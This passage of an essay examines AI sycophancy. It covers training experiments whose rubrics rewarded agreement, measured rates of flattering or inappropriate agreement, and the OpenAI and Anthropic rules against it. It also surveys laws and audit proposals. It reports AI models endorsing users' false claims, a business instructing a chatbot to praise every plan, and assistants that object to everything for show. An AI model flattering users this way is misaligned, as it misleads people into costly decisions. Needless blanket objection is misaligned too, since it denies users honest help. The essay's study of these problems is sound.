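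Models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained to suppress them. This gap of 2.95 percentage points was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was 0.34 points at step 10 and 1.66 at step 500, and was still growing when training ended. A model trained with a neutral grader agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, so about two-thirds of the gap came from rewarding the values and the rest from suppressing them.

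The cause is plain in some of the rubrics, which explicitly rewarded agreement as a form of kindness. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views and marked down those that challenge them, and it produced the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A developer could rewrite these rubrics to reward an answer for recognising how the user feels, and to judge separately whether it endorses a false claim.

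The researchers also chose these values because they looked likely to favour sycophancy. When they tested 20 randomly selected values, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. Rewarding mentorship, one of the chosen values, did not raise inappropriate agreement above the neutral level, perhaps because people expect a mentor to correct them. Suppressing empathy did not bring agreement below that level either, so developers can't rely on making an assistant colder to reduce sycophancy.

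### Signs that the two can come apart

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 characters to play, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They measured the characters' agreeableness in the psychological sense, which covers trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, so it overlaps with warmth. Each character then responded to 4,950 opinions from users who invited agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, and in Llama 3.1 8B the correlation reached 0.87.

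Playing a character usually made a model less sycophantic than it was as a plain assistant. On a scale where 1 means always agreeing, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as an assistant and averaged 0.05 in character. More than 99% of its characters, including nearly all of the gentle ones, agreed less than the assistant did. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested, agreeable characters were less sycophantic than disagreeable ones. A kind personality therefore often goes with agreement in these models, but not always.

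Shah and colleagues counted any agreement with an opinion as sycophantic, even if the opinion was reasonable, so their scores don't measure how often the characters endorsed something false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did separate deserved from undeserved agreement. Before they added any personal profile, the rates of inappropriate agreement among their 14 models ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models among the lowest. This range suggests that training choices matter a great deal. But they did not measure warmth, so we can't tell whether the models with low rates were also warm.

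Anthropic aims for both warmth and candor. In *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, a lead author of the constitution, told Axios that saying something hard to hear, without being harsh, is a way of caring for a person. Anthropic's own figures, quoted by Willison (2026), suggest that this is achievable in most conversations but not yet in all. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

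Warmth is hardest to separate from agreement on those two subjects. Someone who describes a quarrel gives only one side of it, and the assistant often has no fact like the rent to support a disagreement. An assistant that takes the user's feelings seriously can then end up accepting the user's account of what the other person did.

A direct test would be to train four copies of the same model, each on a different set of answers: warm and agreeing, warm and correcting, cold and agreeing, or cold and correcting. All four sets would respond to the same mistaken users. If the model trained on warm corrections stayed accurate when new users were sad or stated a false belief, a developer could more confidently let people vote on warmth.

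### What the developers have written

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The assistant may empathise with the reasons for a user's view, but it should not change the facts in its answer when the user takes a side. OpenAI also forbids white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. In the approved answer, the assistant is just as kind as in the rejected one, but it admits that nobody can predict her response instead of assuring the user that she will forgive it if the user is truly sorry.

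This is close to the proposed split, but OpenAI doesn't fix it in advance for everyone, because an explicit instruction can override the rules against sycophancy and lying. That seems reasonable when the user gives the instruction, since someone who asks for a pep talk knows they're getting one. But a business that builds on the model can also give such an instruction, and its customers may never see it. For example, a letting agency could tell its chatbot to praise every business plan. OpenAI warns that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies, but doesn't want the model to police what the business asks for.

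OpenAI is stricter about emotional closeness. A root rule, which nobody can override, forbids the assistant from engaging a user in a relationship that undermines their capacity or desire for human ones. For example, the assistant may offer to talk with a lonely user but may not say that it wishes it could hold them. A user could get flattery by asking for it, but could not get an assistant that encourages them to give up their friends. The rule limits the assistant's manner as well as what it endorses, so OpenAI evidently does not leave some kinds of warmth to preference.

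OpenAI says it wants relatively few rules that nobody can override and a larger set of adjustable defaults, so that users and developers keep as much freedom as safety allows. The release notes list a later update to the document, dated 18 August 2026, that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, as in the kiosk case.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid sycophancy, and to avoid fostering engagement or reliance that is excessive and not in the person's genuine interest. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", the reflective preference discussed earlier. For example, a programmer may be happy never to learn how the code works. Claude can give emotional support to someone who depends on it, but should also show that it cares about their having other support. It should be engaging only in the way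 a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship does them good.

One reason Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules is that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader about itself. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't help the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs. Similarly, a rule requiring an objection to every plan could produce an assistant that objects for show.

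Askell and colleagues also say that firm rules are better when errors would be very harmful, individual judgement may not be robust, or the lack of a commitment would invite manipulation. Support for a dangerous delusion fits that description well, but generous praise for a poem doesn't. The kiosk is in between, since the sum is easy to check but the owner is an adult who may choose to take the risk.

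### What the law reaches

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with manipulation, self-harm and people mistaking a chatbot for a human. Ordinary flattery about a business plan largely escapes them.

The broadest relevant ban, in the European Union's AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Losing £40,000 might count as significant harm. It is much less clear that flattery counts as purposefully manipulative if it emerged from training and the developer was trying to remove it.

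In the United States, the most relevant laws are state laws on companion chatbots. California and New York both require safeguards, but neither state's law requires a chatbot to disagree with users. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar crisis protocol and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

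In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for safeguards, including independent audits. Such a letter can precede enforcement of existing consumer law, but it doesn't itself create a legal duty.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator also published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft would forbid providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce dependence, and would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Like OpenAI's root rule, it targets attachment more than false agreement.

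These laws could protect some of the people whom a popular default would harm most, but they don't replace a developer's rule on endorsement. A law against all undeserved praise would need someone to decide whether the praise in each answer was deserved, and few people would want a government to do that.

### Consent to a limit nobody voted on

Suppose a user understands the kiosk figures, wants to hear that the plan is brilliant, and learns that the assistant won't say so. A few people at a company wrote that rule, and the user never agreed to it. The user would still have had no direct say if a regulator had written it.

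Developers can reply that they publish their rules and the reasons for them. OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a public framework that people should be able to understand and help shape, and Anthropic explains its intentions partly because it expects the explanations to help in training. Published rules let people tell a fault from a policy. If ChatGPT praises the kiosk plan, the owner can point to the Model Spec and call the praise a failure. But publishing rules doesn't mean that users have consented to them, particularly someone who uses the model through a bank's chatbot and has never heard of the document.

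A company can also rewrite its own rules. OpenAI's release notes list updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. Some updates have strengthened protections, and revising the document lets the company correct mistakes. Still, a limit is not firmly fixed if the company can relax it at any time. A developer could make the commitment firmer by promising to give public notice and written reasons before weakening it.

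Another reply is to borrow a standard that the company didn't write. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, urge Anthropic to anchor its undefined ethical terms in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such documents have a legitimacy that no company's own rules can have. They would help define discrimination or degrading treatment, but they are too general to settle whether an assistant should mention the rent.

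The public could also ratify the limit. Before anyone voted on tone, a representative group would vote on the principle and a set of cases showing what it permits and forbids. The majority would be approving a rule that will later overrule majorities, as routinely happens with constitutions. People can sensibly bind themselves when they are calm and have seen the costs. Since truthfulness was the most common wish in the PRISM survey, the principle would have a fair chance of passing, though the cases might be more divisive.

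If the public rejected the limit, the developer could still refuse to help a user harm someone else, but it would have a much weaker case for denying a pep talk to an informed adult who was risking only their own money. Letting users explicitly opt out, as OpenAI does, would address much of that person's objection without making flattery the default for everyone else.

Consent to a rule means little if the assistant doesn't follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. A company that tests its own models can choose easy questions, so outsiders need to run tests as well. OpenAI has made this easier by dedicating the Model Spec to the public domain and releasing evaluation prompts. *SpecEval*, an outside audit, found significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do.

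To test whether warmth is separate from agreement, an auditor could vary the assistant's manner and see whether its verdict changes. The auditor could ask the kiosk question at three warmth settings, as a user who is neutral, excited, sad or already convinced. All 12 answers should give the same advice about the lease. The audit would also need to include plans that work, to catch an assistant that passes by objecting to everything. Standard tests would miss the problem, since the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained did about as well as the originals on most of them.

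Finally, a user who thinks the assistant has wrongly called something false needs a way to challenge it. Within the conversation, the assistant should change its answer in response to new evidence, but not because the user repeats the claim more angrily. For example, if the owner explains that the landlord has agreed to halve the rent, to 37% of sales, the assistant should revise its advice. Disputes about the rule itself, such as whether the assistant treats a religious belief as a factual error, should go to reviewers outside the team responsible for the product's growth, who would publish their decisions. The reviewers couldn't hear each of hundreds of millions of users, but they could take up widely shared complaints and those from small groups that a popular vote would overlook.
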